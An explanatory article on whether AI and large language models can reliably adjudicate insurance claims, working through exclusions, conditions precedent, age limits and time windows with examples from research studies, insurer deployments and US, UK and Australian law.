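# Can AI be relied on to decide insurance claims? Exclusions, age limits, time windows and the oversight they need

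## How is an insurance claim decided, and where does AI come in?

An insurance policy is a contract in which an insurer promises to pay for certain losses in return for a premium. When a policyholder makes a claim for a loss, the insurer must decide whether the claim is payable under the policy and, if so, how much it owes. This process is called claim adjudication. Claims handlers, also called adjusters, have long done it by checking invoices, medical records and photographs against the policy. Insurers now do parts of this work with artificial intelligence (AI), including large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on text to read and write language. Some insurers let software settle claims without human review.

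An insurer can make two kinds of mistake when deciding a claim. It can refuse a claim that the policy covers, which is called a false denial, and the policyholder bears the loss. It can also pay a claim that the policy does not cover, which is called a false approval. The insurer bears that loss, and other customers eventually share it through their premiums.

### The parts of a policy

Most policies consist of the same few kinds of clause. The insuring clause states which losses the insurer will pay for, which in an invented travel policy might include luggage stolen on a trip. An exclusion removes part of this cover, such as cover for theft from an unattended car. An exception restores the excluded cover in stated circumstances, perhaps if the bags were out of sight in a locked boot.

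A condition precedent is something that must be done or be true before the policy takes effect or the insurer has to pay, such as reporting the theft to the police. If the traveller has 24 hours to report it, the condition contains a time window, a period set by the policy in which an act or event must or must not occur. An age limit makes cover depend on a person's age at a stated moment, such as being under 75 on the day of departure. The policy also sets a maximum payment and often a deductible, the first part of the loss, which the policyholder bears. An exclusion and an unmet condition can both leave the traveller without a payment, but they have different legal effects.

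### The hospital cash policy

In *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning*, Kant, Nabi and colleagues (2025) tested LLMs on a simplified version of a hospital benefit policy from the insurer Chubb. The simplified version takes a few minutes to read and is a convenient example because it contains nearly every kind of clause.

The contract runs for one year from the effective date, which is the date the insurer signs. The insurer pays a benefit if the policyholder is hospitalized for sickness or accidental injury while the policy is in effect. For the policy to be in effect, both sides must have signed it, the policyholder must have paid the premium, and it must not have been cancelled. Fraud, misrepresentation, or withholding material information cancels it.

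The policy also requires a wellness visit. The policyholder must see a qualified medical provider no later than six months after the effective date and supply the provider's written confirmation of the visit no later than seven months after that date. Failing to meet this requirement cancels the policy. Until the deadlines arrive, the policy stays in effect with the condition pending.

The policy excludes sickness or injury arising directly or indirectly from skydiving or from serving in the military, as a firefighter or in the police. It also excludes any benefit if the policyholder is 80 or older at the time of the hospitalization.

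The remaining terms are more ordinary. Cover applies at all hours and anywhere in the world, New York law governs the contract, and all payments are in US dollars. Disputes go to arbitration, and under a separate condition precedent, the insurer has no liability in a dispute until an arbitrator makes a valid award. The simplified text doesn't state the benefit amount, and it has no exceptions that restore cover once an exclusion applies.

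### One claim from notification to payment

Kant and colleagues wrote nine sample claims for this contract. One concerns a 65-year-old who goes into hospital with pneumonia five months after the effective date.

A claim begins when the policyholder tells the insurer what happened, a step the industry calls the first notice of loss. A handler then opens a file and asks for proof, such as a discharge letter with the dates and diagnosis for a hospital claim, or a receipt and a police report for a stolen bicycle.

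The handler then checks that the policy was in force on the day of admission by looking up the signature, the premium and any cancellation, and by comparing the admission date with the policy term. Five months into the policy, neither deadline for the wellness visit has passed, so that condition is still pending and the policy is still in force.

The next step is to establish what happened and why. The cause matters as much as the diagnosis. Another of the nine claims is for burns that look like any other accidental injury, but the file shows that the policyholder suffered them on duty as a firefighter. In the pneumonia case, nothing suggests that an excluded activity led to the illness.

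Once the facts are settled, the handler compares them with the insuring clause. Pneumonia is a sickness and the patient went into hospital because of it, so the clause covers the loss. The handler then checks for anything that would defeat the claim. None of the four activities played a part, the patient is well under 80, and the policy's conditions are met. The correct answer in the study is therefore that the policy applies.

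The last step is to calculate the amount. A commercial policy of this type would normally state a sum per day in hospital, so at a hypothetical $200 a day it would pay $800 for a four-day stay. For a damaged house or car, this step can be the most contentious, because the parties may agree that the policy covers the damage but disagree about what the repair should cost.

The steps require different abilities. Checking whether a premium arrived takes a database query, while finding out why somebody fell means reading medical notes that may be vague or contradictory. Applying an exclusion requires reading a contract closely. Kant and colleagues isolated that last ability by instructing the model, in each question, to assume that all conditions not mentioned were satisfied. A working claims department cannot assume this, and a system that reads clauses perfectly can still reach the wrong result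 if it is given the wrong date of admission.

### Coverage and medical necessity

The hospital cash policy in the pneumonia case doesn't require that the patient needed to be in hospital, so nobody asked. Health insurance that pays for treatment commonly covers only medically necessary care, and somebody then has to judge whether a particular patient needed an operation or another week in a rehabilitation unit.

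Whether a patient needs a treatment is a clinical judgement, while coverage depends on what the insurer promised in the contract and whether the facts fit. The two answers can differ. A firefighter burned on duty clearly needs a hospital bed, but the hospital cash policy pays nothing. A health plan may cover back surgery in general, and a reviewer may still conclude that a particular patient would do as well with physiotherapy.

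When insurers write clinical criteria into a contract, it becomes harder to separate applying the contract from making a medical judgment. Kant and colleagues also worked with a Stanford University student health plan that bases cover for assisted reproduction partly on a blood test for follicle-stimulating hormone, which is used to gauge how the ovaries will respond to treatment. Women aged 39 and over need a result from the previous six months. To use her own eggs, a woman under 40 needs a level below 19 in her most recent test, while a woman of 40 or over needs to have stayed below 19 in every earlier unmedicated test. Comparing numbers and dates therefore settles much of what a specialist might otherwise weigh.

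An AI system can read a contract well enough to handle such a clause correctly and still be unable to tell how long a stroke patient needs nursing care. Much of the litigation over automated health insurance denials is about questions more like the second.

### What "AI" means in a claims department

The term "AI" covers very different technologies. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a credit rating agency that specialises in insurers, offered US state regulators three working definitions at a meeting in Columbus, Ohio, on August 13, 2026. The minutes appear in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the regulators' joint body.

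Predictive AI, in Imsirovic's terms, uses data to score, rank, classify or flag, for example to sort incoming claims by urgency. It usually supports a decision inside a well-defined process. Generative AI creates new content. It summarises documents, drafts language or pulls details out of unstructured text, and it can sound confident when it is wrong. Agentic AI works through a series of steps toward a goal. It can look up information, use other software, update a record and move a case along, so it may act on the process directly, while other systems only inform a person. It can also have the weaknesses of the other two kinds, since it may rely on a predictive score or a generated summary.

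Imsirovic told the regulators not to treat the labels as a ranking of danger. A predictive model can do a lot of harm if nobody checks its score before the insurer acts on it. He asked instead how much depends on the output, how much the system can do on its own, whether the company can explain a result, how quickly the system can change, and how much the insurer relies on an outside supplier. He put preparing claim summaries for adjusters among the uses where a person still decides but has to review the output properly. He put systems that route and pay claims by themselves in his most demanding group.

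Where an insurer uses AI in the claims process therefore matters more to the claimant than what kind of AI it is. A system may summarise the file for a handler, recommend a decision, approve claims without a person, or deny them without a person. Insurers have deployed systems in all four roles, although people dispute whether the software in the only clear example of denial without a person counts as AI.

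### What insurers have put into use

The US insurer Travelers uses generative AI at the start of the claims process. Insurance Journal's *AI Claim Assistant Now Taking Auto Damage Claims Calls at Travelers* (2026) describes a voice system, built with OpenAI's models, that answers customers' calls, initially about car damage. Travelers calls the system agentic. It records claims and does not decide coverage, but it also answers questions about the policy and helps customers decide whether to file. A caller who is wrongly told that a loss is not covered may hang up without filing a claim, which leaves no denial for anyone to review or appeal.

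The next step is summarising the documents. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (Lieberthal, Tran and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that does this for injury claims. An LLM reads each document separately, then combines the results into one record for the claim, with entries such as the severity of the injury and the risk of litigation. The model must cite evidence from the documents for every entry. Two clinicians checked 14 of these entries on synthetic files and rated the accuracy at 4 out of 5 or better in every category. That is encouraging for a prototype, but real files are messier, and the researchers accept that their safeguards cannot catch every coherent but wrong reading. The prototype was built to help actuaries estimate costs. Omissions matter more in adjudication, because if a summary leaves out how the patient was injured, the handler may never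 think to look for an exclusion.

The German insurer Allianz has a tool called Insurance Copilot that makes recommendations to claims handlers. It flags factors an adjuster might miss, partly to avoid unnecessary payouts. The claims handler makes the final decision on coverage and payment.

Allianz's Project Nemo, launched in Australia in July 2025, covers far more of the process, but for far smaller claims of up to 500 Australian dollars for food that spoils in a power cut. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* follows an imaginary customer in Adelaide, Laura, who loses $250 worth of food after a storm. Seven AI agents share the work. A planner starts the process and a cyber agent watches over data security. A coverage agent checks that Laura's policy includes spoilage in severe weather, a weather agent checks that there was a storm, and a fraud agent looks for signs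 of fraud. A payout agent works out the amount. Finally, an audit agent writes up the other agents' decisions for an employee, who makes the payment decision. The claim reaches the employee in less than five minutes. Apart from the planning and security agents, the division of labour is close to the one in the pneumonia claim.

Allianz's statements about who decides claims are not fully consistent. In the account of Laura's claim, an executive says that payout decisions under Nemo are, by design, never automated. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, published in March 2026, says only that potential rejections go to experienced claims handlers. It would be odd to single out rejections if a person still decided every claim. Sending only rejections to people would be a defensible design for claims this small, because it guards against false denials, and a false approval costs the insurer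 a few hundred dollars at most. But it would not catch an approval for too little, such as $150 on Laura's $250 claim, which is a partial refusal.

Allianz says it can process pet insurance claims in Germany without human involvement. Customers upload a vet's invoice, software reads it, and AI models check details such as the invoice date and policy number against the policy data. If the result is uncertain, the case goes to a human expert. In 2025, Allianz processed 49.7% of these claims fully automatically and paid simple ones within a few hours.

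Travelers works on a larger scale. It handled 1.5 million claims in 2025 and paid out more than $23 billion, according to figures its chief executive, Alan Schnitzer, gave investment analysts in January (Carrier Management, 2026). He said more than half of all claims are eligible for straight-through processing, in which a claim normally runs from report to payment without a handler, and customers choose it about two-thirds of the time. Those proportions suggest that more than a third of claims, or around half a million a year, are processed this way. Schnitzer did not break the straight-through figures down by type of claim or say how much of the processing involves AI rather than conventional software.

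Lemonade is a US company that sells renters', home, car and pet insurance through an app. According to its *2025 Form 10-K*, the annual report it files with the US securities regulator, a claims bot called AI Jim takes the first notice of loss 96% of the time, and the company had automated roughly 55% of claims by the end of 2025. The bot hands off claims that it has no authority to settle or that raise concerns. According to the filing, claims are "often paid or declined" through the bot within seconds.

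The word "declined" is hard to reconcile with an earlier promise from Lemonade. In May 2021, after a public row over remarks about analysing customers' videos for fraud, the company wrote: "We have never, and will never, let AI auto-reject claims." It said this was because AI is non-deterministic and has shown bias. Fortune (2021) reported the denial. Lemonade explained that its bot, AI Jim, rejects claims by applying preset rules, so no artificial intelligence decides them. Mind Matters (2021) quoted this explanation with some scepticism.

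A fixed rule gives the same answer every time and can be read by an auditor, which can't safely be assumed of an LLM. But a rule can also misstate the policy, and a customer whose claim it rejects in four seconds gets no more human attention than if a neural network had rejected it. The annual report does not explain whether the bot still declines claims by rules alone.

These companies are probably ahead of the industry as a whole. Schnitzer told analysts that agentic AI was already part of Travelers' daily operations. Seven months later, Imsirovic said that agentic systems at insurers in general were mostly in early pilots and lower-stakes roles, such as answering frequently asked questions.

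### Why automate, and where claims managers would stop

Speed is the benefit insurers mention first, and it is clear for small claims. Before Nemo, a food spoilage claim could wait for days while handlers dealt with damaged houses. Allianz now settles claims under $500 in less than a day. Storms and floods produce thousands of such claims at once, when insurers have no staff to spare. AI can also reduce routine work on quiet days. Insurance Post cites an estimate from Shift Technology that reading documents and similar chores take up roughly 30% of a handler's time, though Shift is a software supplier and has an incentive to give a high figure.

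The savings are visible in some insurers' figures. Lemonade reports that its cost of handling a pet claim fell from $65 to $14. Travelers has cut its claims call centre staff by a third and planned to merge four centres into two during 2026.

Consistency is the more interesting argument for AI because it concerns the quality of decisions. Lieberthal and colleagues point out that manual review of claim files varies between reviewers, and two policyholders with the same loss ought to get the same answer. A single AI system could provide that consistency if it treats like cases alike, but it would also repeat its mistakes. A handler who misreads a deadline affects only the claims they review, whereas a system with the same misreading applies it to every claimant until somebody notices.

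None of these companies' statements includes an error rate. Allianz mentions dashboards that compare the AI's outputs with actual claim outcomes, so it presumably has an error rate for Nemo, but it has published only processing times.

Many people who run claims departments would let AI handle tasks but not make decisions, a preference Davis (2026) reported in *Why claims leaders want AI to automate tasks, not decisions*. Green (2026), in *Claims AI's safest first win*, draws a similar boundary, with AI helping to assemble the facts and a person judging them. Sedgwick (2026), a large claims administrator, describes the technology's best role as "decision support at scale". In Insurance Business' *AI's claims payoff*, the UK president of Crawford & Company, a loss adjusting firm, listed promising uses including intake, triage, fraud detection and decision support. Sedgwick and Crawford both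 sell the services of human adjusters, so the position suits them commercially, but customers seem to share some of the concern. Melissa Hill, Allianz's head of claims for North America, said at an industry event covered by Carrier Management (2026) that customers most often ask her whether they will still be able to talk to their adjuster.

Adjusters are less enthusiastic about AI than their managers are, even when it only helps with tasks. TechSpot's *Claims adjusters say AI is making the insurance process harder, not easier* (2026) reports an analysis by the employer-review site Glassdoor in which 98% of claims adjusters' reviews that mentioned AI were negative, the highest share of any occupation examined. People who mention AI in a review of their employer are likely to be the annoyed ones, so the figure is weak evidence about adjusters as a whole, but it is still a poor result for tools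 that managers say relieve drudgery.

The line between a task and a decision is also less clear than it sounds. In Project Nemo, checking coverage and setting the payout both count as tasks, and the software has done both by the time the employee sees Laura's claim. Whether the employee then decides anything depends on whether they have enough information, time and authority to question the result, which Imsirovic said any reviewer needs. When he asks insurers how they govern their AI, they most consistently answer that a human is in the loop. Most tell him this in conversation, and he has seen little of it in writing.

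## How do exclusions and conditions precedent work, and how are they misread?

Anyone deciding a claim, whether a person or a program, has to combine the policy's clauses correctly. *InsLogicBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) expresses this combination in formal logic to generate 2,621 test claims with known answers from 110 Chinese insurance policies. It adapts a scheme from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who analysed everyday arguments as conclusions that hold unless something rebuts them. In a policy, the insuring clause supports payment, an exclusion defeats that support, and an exception defeats the exclusion.

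### The coverage formula

In simplified form, the insurer should pay if:

**(C₁ and C₂ and … and Cₘ) and not [(E₁ and not X₁) or (E₂ and not X₂) or … or (Eₙ and not Xₙ)]**

Each C is a condition of cover, such as a hospital stay while the policy is in force. Each E is the trigger of an exclusion, and the X beside it is the exception to that exclusion. If an exclusion has no exception, as in the hospital cash policy, X is always false. If a policy offers several separate benefits, a claim has to meet the conditions of only one of them.

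Conditions join with "and" because each one narrows the insurer's promise. Exclusions join with "or" because each removes a separate risk, whatever else is true of the claim. A skydiving injury is still excluded even if the skydiver is only 30. A single condition can also contain "or". The hospital cash policy pays for "sickness or accidental injury", which is one condition that a policyholder can meet in two ways.

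Kant and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, to translate the hospital cash policy into program code. Some of its programs applied the exclusions only to people who had both done an excluded activity and reached 80, although either one is enough under the policy. If the firefighter burned on duty in Query 1 is 40, the insurer owes nothing because firefighting is an excluded activity. The faulty programs would pay the claim because the firefighter is under 80, which is a false approval.

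Other swaps of "and" and "or" cause different errors. If "or" joined the conditions of cover, a claimant who had paid the premium would qualify for a benefit without any hospital stay. If "sickness or accidental injury" became "sickness and accidental injury", the pneumonia patient would be wrongly denied a benefit for not also having an injury.

Mistakes are especially easy to make when turning a list of exclusions into a test for approval. "No exclusion applies" means that skydiving played no part, and military service played no part, and so on, so the policy's "or" has to become "and". A rule that keeps the "or" would pay if the injury did not come from skydiving or did not come from military service. It would therefore pay the soldier in Query 8, who was hurt in a training exercise, because the injury did not come from skydiving.

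The age limit in the hospital cash policy is the fifth item in a list of things that an injury might arise "out of", where it makes no grammatical sense. On a very literal reading, it might exclude only injuries caused by old age. Kant and colleagues treat it as a separate exclusion, which is almost certainly what the drafter meant.

The formula also makes approving a claim more work than denying it, because approval requires checking every condition and exclusion, while a single failure is enough for denial. Liu and colleagues found that when a claim failed on two grounds, models often reached the right verdict but explained it incompletely, probably because they stopped after finding one ground. The policyholder may then win an appeal on that ground and be refused again for a reason nobody had mentioned.

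### Exceptions inside exclusions

Liu and colleagues use a sample policy that withdraws cover if the policyholder fails to notify the insurer promptly, unless the insurer "already knew through other means". Suppose a cyclist goes into hospital after a fall and doesn't contact the insurer for two months. The delay triggers the exclusion, but if the hospital told the insurer on the day of admission, the exception applies and the insurer should pay. If nobody told the insurer, the exclusion applies. Had the cyclist given notice the same day, the exclusion would not have been triggered, whatever the insurer had heard from others.

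A reader who overlooks the exception will wrongly deny a claim. A reader who applies it too broadly will wrongly approve one, because an exception restores only the cover that its own exclusion took away. The sample policy also excludes incidents arising from driving under the influence. If a drunk driver crashes and reports it late, but the police inform the insurer, the exception excuses the late notice but the drink-driving exclusion still applies.

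Kant and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3-mini made an exception too broad when it wrote code for the Stanford student health plan. The plan has a special rule on blood tests for women aged 40 and over with premature ovarian failure. The model's program applied the rule to all women aged 40 and over, so some women qualified who should not have. Liu and colleagues tested eight models, and all of them decided claims less accurately when an exception was involved.

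### Who has to prove what

The formula works only if somebody knows whether each C, E and X is true, but real claim files are missing facts. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by stating every necessary fact in their test claims. Courts deal with it through the burden of proof, which determines who loses if a fact remains unknown. Usually the policyholder must prove a loss of the kind the insuring clause describes, and the insurer must then prove that an exclusion applies.

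A New Jersey appeal court ruled on this point in July 2026 in *Caliciotti v. Progressive*, a car insurance case described by Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that writes from the policyholder's side. The head gasket in a customer's car blew, damaging the engine and cutting the power without warning. Her policy covered sudden, direct and accidental damage but excluded losses "due and confined to" wear and tear or mechanical breakdown, and Progressive refused to pay. At trial, the judge barred the insurer's only witness from giving expert evidence about the cause, and dismissed the policyholder's case because she had no expert either.

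The appeal court reversed the decision. The policyholder had shown a sudden and accidental loss, so the insurer, not the policyholder, needed an expert. The ruling is unpublished and applies an old rule, but that rule changed the result. A claims handler or an LLM could match "blown head gasket" to "mechanical breakdown" and deny the claim without noticing that nobody had established the cause.

A missing fact can therefore lead to payment under one clause and refusal under another. Suppose a file for the hospital cash policy describes a firefighter's burns but doesn't show whether the fire was at work or at home. The insurer can refuse the claim only if it proves the burns happened on duty, so without that proof it should pay. But if the file contains no evidence of a hospital stay, the policyholder hasn't proved a loss and the insurer can refuse. A system that treats every gap the same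 way will either wrongly refuse the firefighter's claim or pay for hospital stays that may never have happened. The insurer should first ask the claimant or the hospital for the missing fact, and rely on the burden of proof only when there is nothing more to find out.

The law is less settled on who must prove an exception. American courts don't all agree, but many make the policyholder prove it because it restores cover. Under the sample policy, the cyclist might then have to prove what the insurer already knew, although the evidence would be in the insurer's records.

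The burden of proof can also depend on whether a drafter put a clause among the exclusions or the conditions of cover. "No cover if the policyholder fails to give notice" and "cover only if the policyholder gives notice" are logically equivalent, so they produce the same answer when the facts are complete. But suppose the policyholder remembers phoning the insurer, and the insurer has no record of the call. If the clause is an exclusion, the insurer would normally have to prove that no notice came. If it is a condition of cover, the policyholder may have to prove the call. An AI system that moves the clause from one list to the other will pass any test with complete facts, and the error will appear only in claims where facts are missing.

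### The police officer's ankle

The hospital cash policy's exclusion for police work applies only if the sickness or injury arises "directly or indirectly out of" that work. In Query 9, the policyholder is a serving police officer who goes into hospital because their son bit them on the ankle. The study's answer is that the policy applies, since police work did not cause the injury. Six of the seven models tested, all from early 2025 or before, got this wrong every time when they answered directly from the text.

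Kant and colleagues attribute the mistake to a failure to distinguish being a police officer from being injured through police service. The firefighter in Query 1 and the soldier in Query 8 don't test this distinction, because in both claims the person's occupation and the cause of the injury lead to the same decision. A system that only looked for the words "firefighter", "military" and "police" would decide those two claims correctly but wrongly deny the officer's.

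If a suspect had bitten the officer during an arrest, the exclusion would clearly apply. The word "indirectly" makes other cases harder. The son might have bitten the officer while the officer was demonstrating an arrest hold at home, or the bite might have become infected because the officer was on a long shift and couldn't clean it. An insurer could link the injury to police work in either case. Courts read exclusions narrowly, as Lowenstein Sandler points out, but "indirectly" is deliberately broad, and the contract doesn't say how remote a connection can be.

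Other policies use different causal wording. The New Jersey car policy's exclusion for damage "due and confined to" wear and tear is much narrower, since it would not apply to damage that went beyond wear and tear. New York's Insurance Law sets out standard clauses for individual health policies in *Individual accident and health insurance policy provisions*, on the New York State Senate's website. One optional clause removes cover if the policyholder's attempt to commit a felony was "a contributing cause" of the loss, even if it was not the main cause.

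Another optional clause in the same statute depends on the policyholder's occupation, whether or not the job caused the loss. If the policyholder has moved to a job that the insurer classes as more hazardous, the insurer pays only the benefit that the premium would have bought at the rate for the new job. Under that clause, an office worker who joined the police after buying the policy could receive less for a bite from their own child. The models' reading of Query 9 is therefore close to a term that a real policy might contain, but this policy has no such term.

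### Is a punch to one's own face an accident?

Query 5 concerns a policyholder who goes into hospital after punching their own face to show off for friends. Kant and colleagues count "does not apply" as the correct answer, because the policy covers only sickness or accidental injury and the punch was deliberate. Most of the models answered that the policy did apply.

The answer is open to dispute. The policyholder meant to throw the punch but presumably didn't mean to end up in hospital. If "accidental" describes the act, the claim fails, but if it describes the injury, the claim may well succeed. The contract doesn't define the term, but it refers to "accidental injury", which gives some support to the second reading. If someone deliberately jumps off a wall and breaks an ankle, most people would still call the broken ankle an accident.

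A definition might settle the matter, though not necessarily in the insurer's favour. The sample policy in *InsLogicBench* defines accidental injury as "bodily harm caused solely by external, non-disease-related events". That rules out Liu and colleagues' example of a fall brought on by high blood pressure. It arguably includes a blow from a fist, even the policyholder's own, because it does not mention intention.

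Insurers that don't want to pay for such injuries usually exclude self-inflicted harm explicitly. The hospital cash policy has no such exclusion, and an American court would be reluctant to add one. In another case that Lowenstein Sandler describes, several hotels' insurers asked Pennsylvania's Supreme Court to excuse them, on grounds of public policy, from covering claims over sex trafficking, although their contracts didn't exclude such claims. In July 2026 the court unanimously refused to act as a "super-scrivener" and add an exclusion.

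The face-puncher's insurer would have to argue from the word "accidental" in the description of what the policy covers. This helps the insurer in one way, because the policyholder normally has to prove that the loss fits that description, whereas the insurer would have to prove that a self-harm exclusion applied. But courts tend to resolve real ambiguity in the policyholder's favour. A lawyer could defend either answer to Query 5, so a model that answers "yes" hasn't necessarily misread the contract.

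### Conditions precedent

A condition precedent usually concerns what the parties have done more than the kind of loss. Some conditions must be met before the policy takes effect, such as the signatures and the premium in the hospital cash policy. Others apply to a particular claim, such as giving notice or supplying proof. A policyholder who fails to meet one of these may lose the claim but keep the policy.

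Pinsent Masons' *Insurance Act 2015 changes to conditions precedent* explains that, under English law before the Act took effect, an insurer could decline a claim if the policyholder had breached a condition precedent. If the policyholder had breached an ordinary condition, the insurer could only seek damages, which were of little use because it had rarely lost much. Insurers therefore had good reason to call every term a condition precedent, but the label alone did not make it one.

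Searching a contract for the phrase "condition precedent" is an equally poor way to find these conditions. In the hospital cash policy, the phrase appears only in the arbitration clause, although the premium and wellness visit requirements work as conditions precedent.

Premium payment is the easiest condition to check under the hospital cash policy, which requires a single payment at signing. Monthly premiums are harder to check under the New York standard clauses, which give the policyholder a grace period for every payment after the first, during which the policy stays in force. A system that denies a claim because a payment was overdue on the day of admission would be wrong if the grace period was still running.

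The hospital cash policy mentions written "proof of claim" but contains no instructions for supplying it, and it has no notice clause. The New York clauses require notice within 20 days of the loss or as soon afterwards as is reasonably possible. They also excuse late proof, up to a longer final deadline, if the policyholder could not reasonably have supplied it in time. A patient who was unconscious for six weeks would not lose the claim because of that delay. If the insurer does not send its claim forms within 15 days of receiving notice, the policyholder can submit written proof in another form. To apply that clause, a system needs data on the insurer's actions as well as the claimant's.

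The arbitration clause in the hospital cash policy is the easiest to get wrong in the formula. It requires an arbitrator's award only if there is a dispute, so the condition is met when there is no dispute or there is an award. A program that checked only for an award would deny every undisputed claim, because those claims don't go to arbitration.

Under the clause, a policyholder who doesn't begin arbitration within three months of the parties' failure to settle a dispute loses the right to claim. The clause also cites "the Arbitration Act (Cap. 10)", which matches a Singapore statute, although New York law governs the contract.

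Whether such a clause binds the policyholder depends on the jurisdiction. Australian law makes arbitration clauses void in most insurance contracts (Herzfeld, 2009). Washington State's Supreme Court has held mandatory arbitration clauses in insurance policies unenforceable (National Law Review, *Mandatory Arbitration Struck Down Washington*). But in 2025 the federal appeal court that covers New York abandoned its own 1995 precedent and ruled that state laws of this kind do not override the New York Convention, a treaty on international arbitration (Simpson Thacher, *Abrogating Precedent*, 2025). A customer with a foreign insurer may therefore have to arbitrate a dispute that a neighbour with a domestic insurer could take to court.

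### Laws that soften the conditions

Strict enforcement of a condition precedent can defeat a claim over a failure that made no difference. Most American states limit this for late notice through the notice-prejudice rule. Under this rule, a delay defeats the claim only if it harmed the insurer, for example because the damaged car was scrapped before anyone could inspect it. States differ on which policies the rule covers and on who must prove the harm.

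New York has a separate statute for conditions that concern the risk itself, section 3106 of its Insurance Law, *Warranty defined; effect of breach*. It calls these conditions warranties, and a breach defeats a claim only if it "materially increases the risk" of a covered loss. One decision published by the New York Courts held that an insurer could rely on a missing smoke detector only if its absence was material. New York Appellate Digest reports a contrasting case, in which the insurer could refuse cover because the policy required a "fully operational" fire alarm and nobody had activated it. Section 3106 does not change requirements for notice, proof or other conduct after the loss.

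In the United Kingdom, section 11 of the Insurance Act 2015 applies to terms that tend to reduce the risk of a particular kind of loss, or of loss at a particular place or time. The insurer cannot rely on a breach of such a term if the policyholder shows that the breach "could not have increased the risk of the loss which actually occurred". In an example from the Act's official notes, a homeowner fits the wrong kind of window lock and then suffers a flood, which the insurer should still pay for. According to the notes, section 11 can also apply to exclusions, but not to terms that define the risk as a whole, such as a ban on using a vehicle commercially.

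Section 54 of Australia's Insurance Contracts Act 1984 (AustLII) covers acts and omissions after the contract began. If the policyholder's failure could not reasonably have contributed to an insured loss, the insurer must still pay but can deduct an amount for the harm the failure did to its interests. If the failure could have contributed, the insurer may refuse to pay unless the policyholder proves that it caused no part of the loss. Chamberlains' *How Can Section 54 Assist Your Claim For Insurance Cover?* (2024) gives late notice as its example of a breach that would not normally let the insurer refuse. The coverage formula gives only a yes or no, so it can't express a reduced payment.

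The British and Australian tests can produce different results. Suppose a policy requires a deadlock on the front door, the owner never fits one, and a burglar climbs in through a back window. An Australian policyholder can prove that the missing lock caused no part of the loss. A British insurer could argue that a house without the lock was at greater risk of burglary, and the official notes say the test does not depend on whether the breach actually caused the loss.

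The table applies these laws to two cases. In one, a holder of the hospital cash policy never has the required wellness visit and later breaks a leg in a fall. In the other, a policyholder gives late notice under a policy that makes prompt notice a condition precedent.

| Rule applied | No wellness visit, then a fall | Late notice of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Contract wording alone | No payment | No payment |
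| New York, section 3106 | Probably payment, unless missing the visit materially increased the risk of injury | Section 3106 does not help, but other New York rules may |
| UK, section 11 | Payment if the policyholder shows that the missed visit could not have increased the risk of the fall | Section 11 probably does not help, since prompt notice cannot prevent a loss that has already happened |
| Australia, section 54 | Payment if the policyholder proves that the missed visit caused no part of the loss | Payment, less an amount for any harm to the insurer |

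The New York answer on the wellness visit depends on a court treating the visit as a warranty, which seems likely because a check-up tends to reduce the risk of illness. Under the statute, breach of a warranty about one kind of loss does not defeat a claim for another, which also helps the policyholder because the contract covers sickness and accidental injury separately. The answer would be less certain if the policyholder had fallen after a dizzy spell that a doctor might have predicted.

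The hospital cash policy doesn't set out any of this law and refers to it only in a sentence choosing the law of New York. The insurer is still bound by it. Under *Non-conforming contracts*, another section of the Insurance Law, if a policy issued in New York violates the statute, courts enforce it as if it complied. The models that answered Kant and colleagues' questions directly received only the contract, the claim and a few instructions. The study's reference answers also follow the wording of the contract, but a New York court could award a benefit where that wording gives none.

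## How should time windows and age limits be calculated?

The hard part of automating time windows and age limits is choosing the dates, since the arithmetic is trivial. Anyone applying a time window has to know which event starts the period, which unit the policy counts in, whether the last day is included, and on what date to apply the test. Age limits raise the same four questions, with birth as the starting event. Policies often leave at least one of these questions open, and the law sometimes settles it in a way nobody could guess from the policy's wording.

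### The wellness visit, worked through

Suppose the hospital cash policy takes effect on 1 January 2026, the day the insurer signs it. The policyholder must then have the wellness visit by 1 July and supply written confirmation by 1 August. Both deadlines are worded "no later than", so the visit can take place on 1 July itself but not after.

In 2026 the second deadline moves, because 1 August is a Saturday. The New York statute that covers this is on the New York State Senate's page *Public holiday, Saturday or Sunday in contractual obligations* (2014). If the period for performing a condition in a contract ends on a weekend or public holiday, the party can perform it on the next business day, unless the contract shows a different intention. The hospital cash policy shows none, so confirmation on Monday 3 August should be in time, but a program given only the contract would reject it.

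If the policyholder goes into hospital on 1 May without having had the visit, the wellness condition is "still pending", as it was for the pneumonia patient in Query 3, so the insurer should pay.

The insurer may not review the claim until 15 September, by which time the policyholder has missed both deadlines. The claim still depends on the policy's status on 1 May, but a program that looks up the current status will find the policy cancelled and wrongly deny the claim. This mistake is almost inevitable if the database stores only the current status.

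The cancellation clause leaves some doubt because it treats the policy as cancelled if the policyholder has not met the wellness condition in time, but doesn't say when the cancellation takes effect. An insurer could argue that it applies from 1 January, particularly as the same sentence covers fraud, and insurers usually want fraud to undo a policy from the start. That reading seems to conflict with the rule that a pending condition is enough. If a visit missed in July could cancel cover for May, the insurer could not safely pay any claim until the visit was confirmed. New York's optional cancellation clause for health policies, in the statute published by the New York State Senate, preserves "any claim originating prior to the effective date of cancellation". That clause doesn't settle the point, because it concerns cancellation by written notice in a policy's first 90 days. But a court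 would probably take the same approach and award the benefit.

Testing on the wrong date can also cause a false approval. Suppose the visit took place in June, the policyholder went into hospital on 15 August, and the confirmation arrived on 1 September, eight months after the effective date. On 15 August the deadline had passed with no confirmation, so the policy was not in effect. A system that only checks in mid-September whether a confirmation is on file will find one and pay the claim.

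The table gives the results under the contract wording, assuming cancellation is not retroactive. State law may excuse a missed condition, as explained in the last section.

| Hospitalization | Wellness visit | Tested on the hospitalization date | Tested on 15 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May | Never took place | Pay | Refuse |
| 1 May | June, confirmed 1 September | Pay | Refuse, or pay if the system checks only that a confirmation exists |
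| 15 August | June, confirmed 1 September | Refuse | Refuse, or pay if the system checks only that a confirmation exists |
| 15 August | June, confirmed 20 July | Pay | Pay |

A hospitalization on 15 July is harder to classify if the policyholder has not had the visit. The deadline for the visit has passed but the deadline for confirming it has not, and the contract treats the visit and its confirmation as a single condition. The policyholder could argue that the condition was still pending. The insurer would answer that it was not, because nobody could meet it any longer, and this seems the stronger argument.

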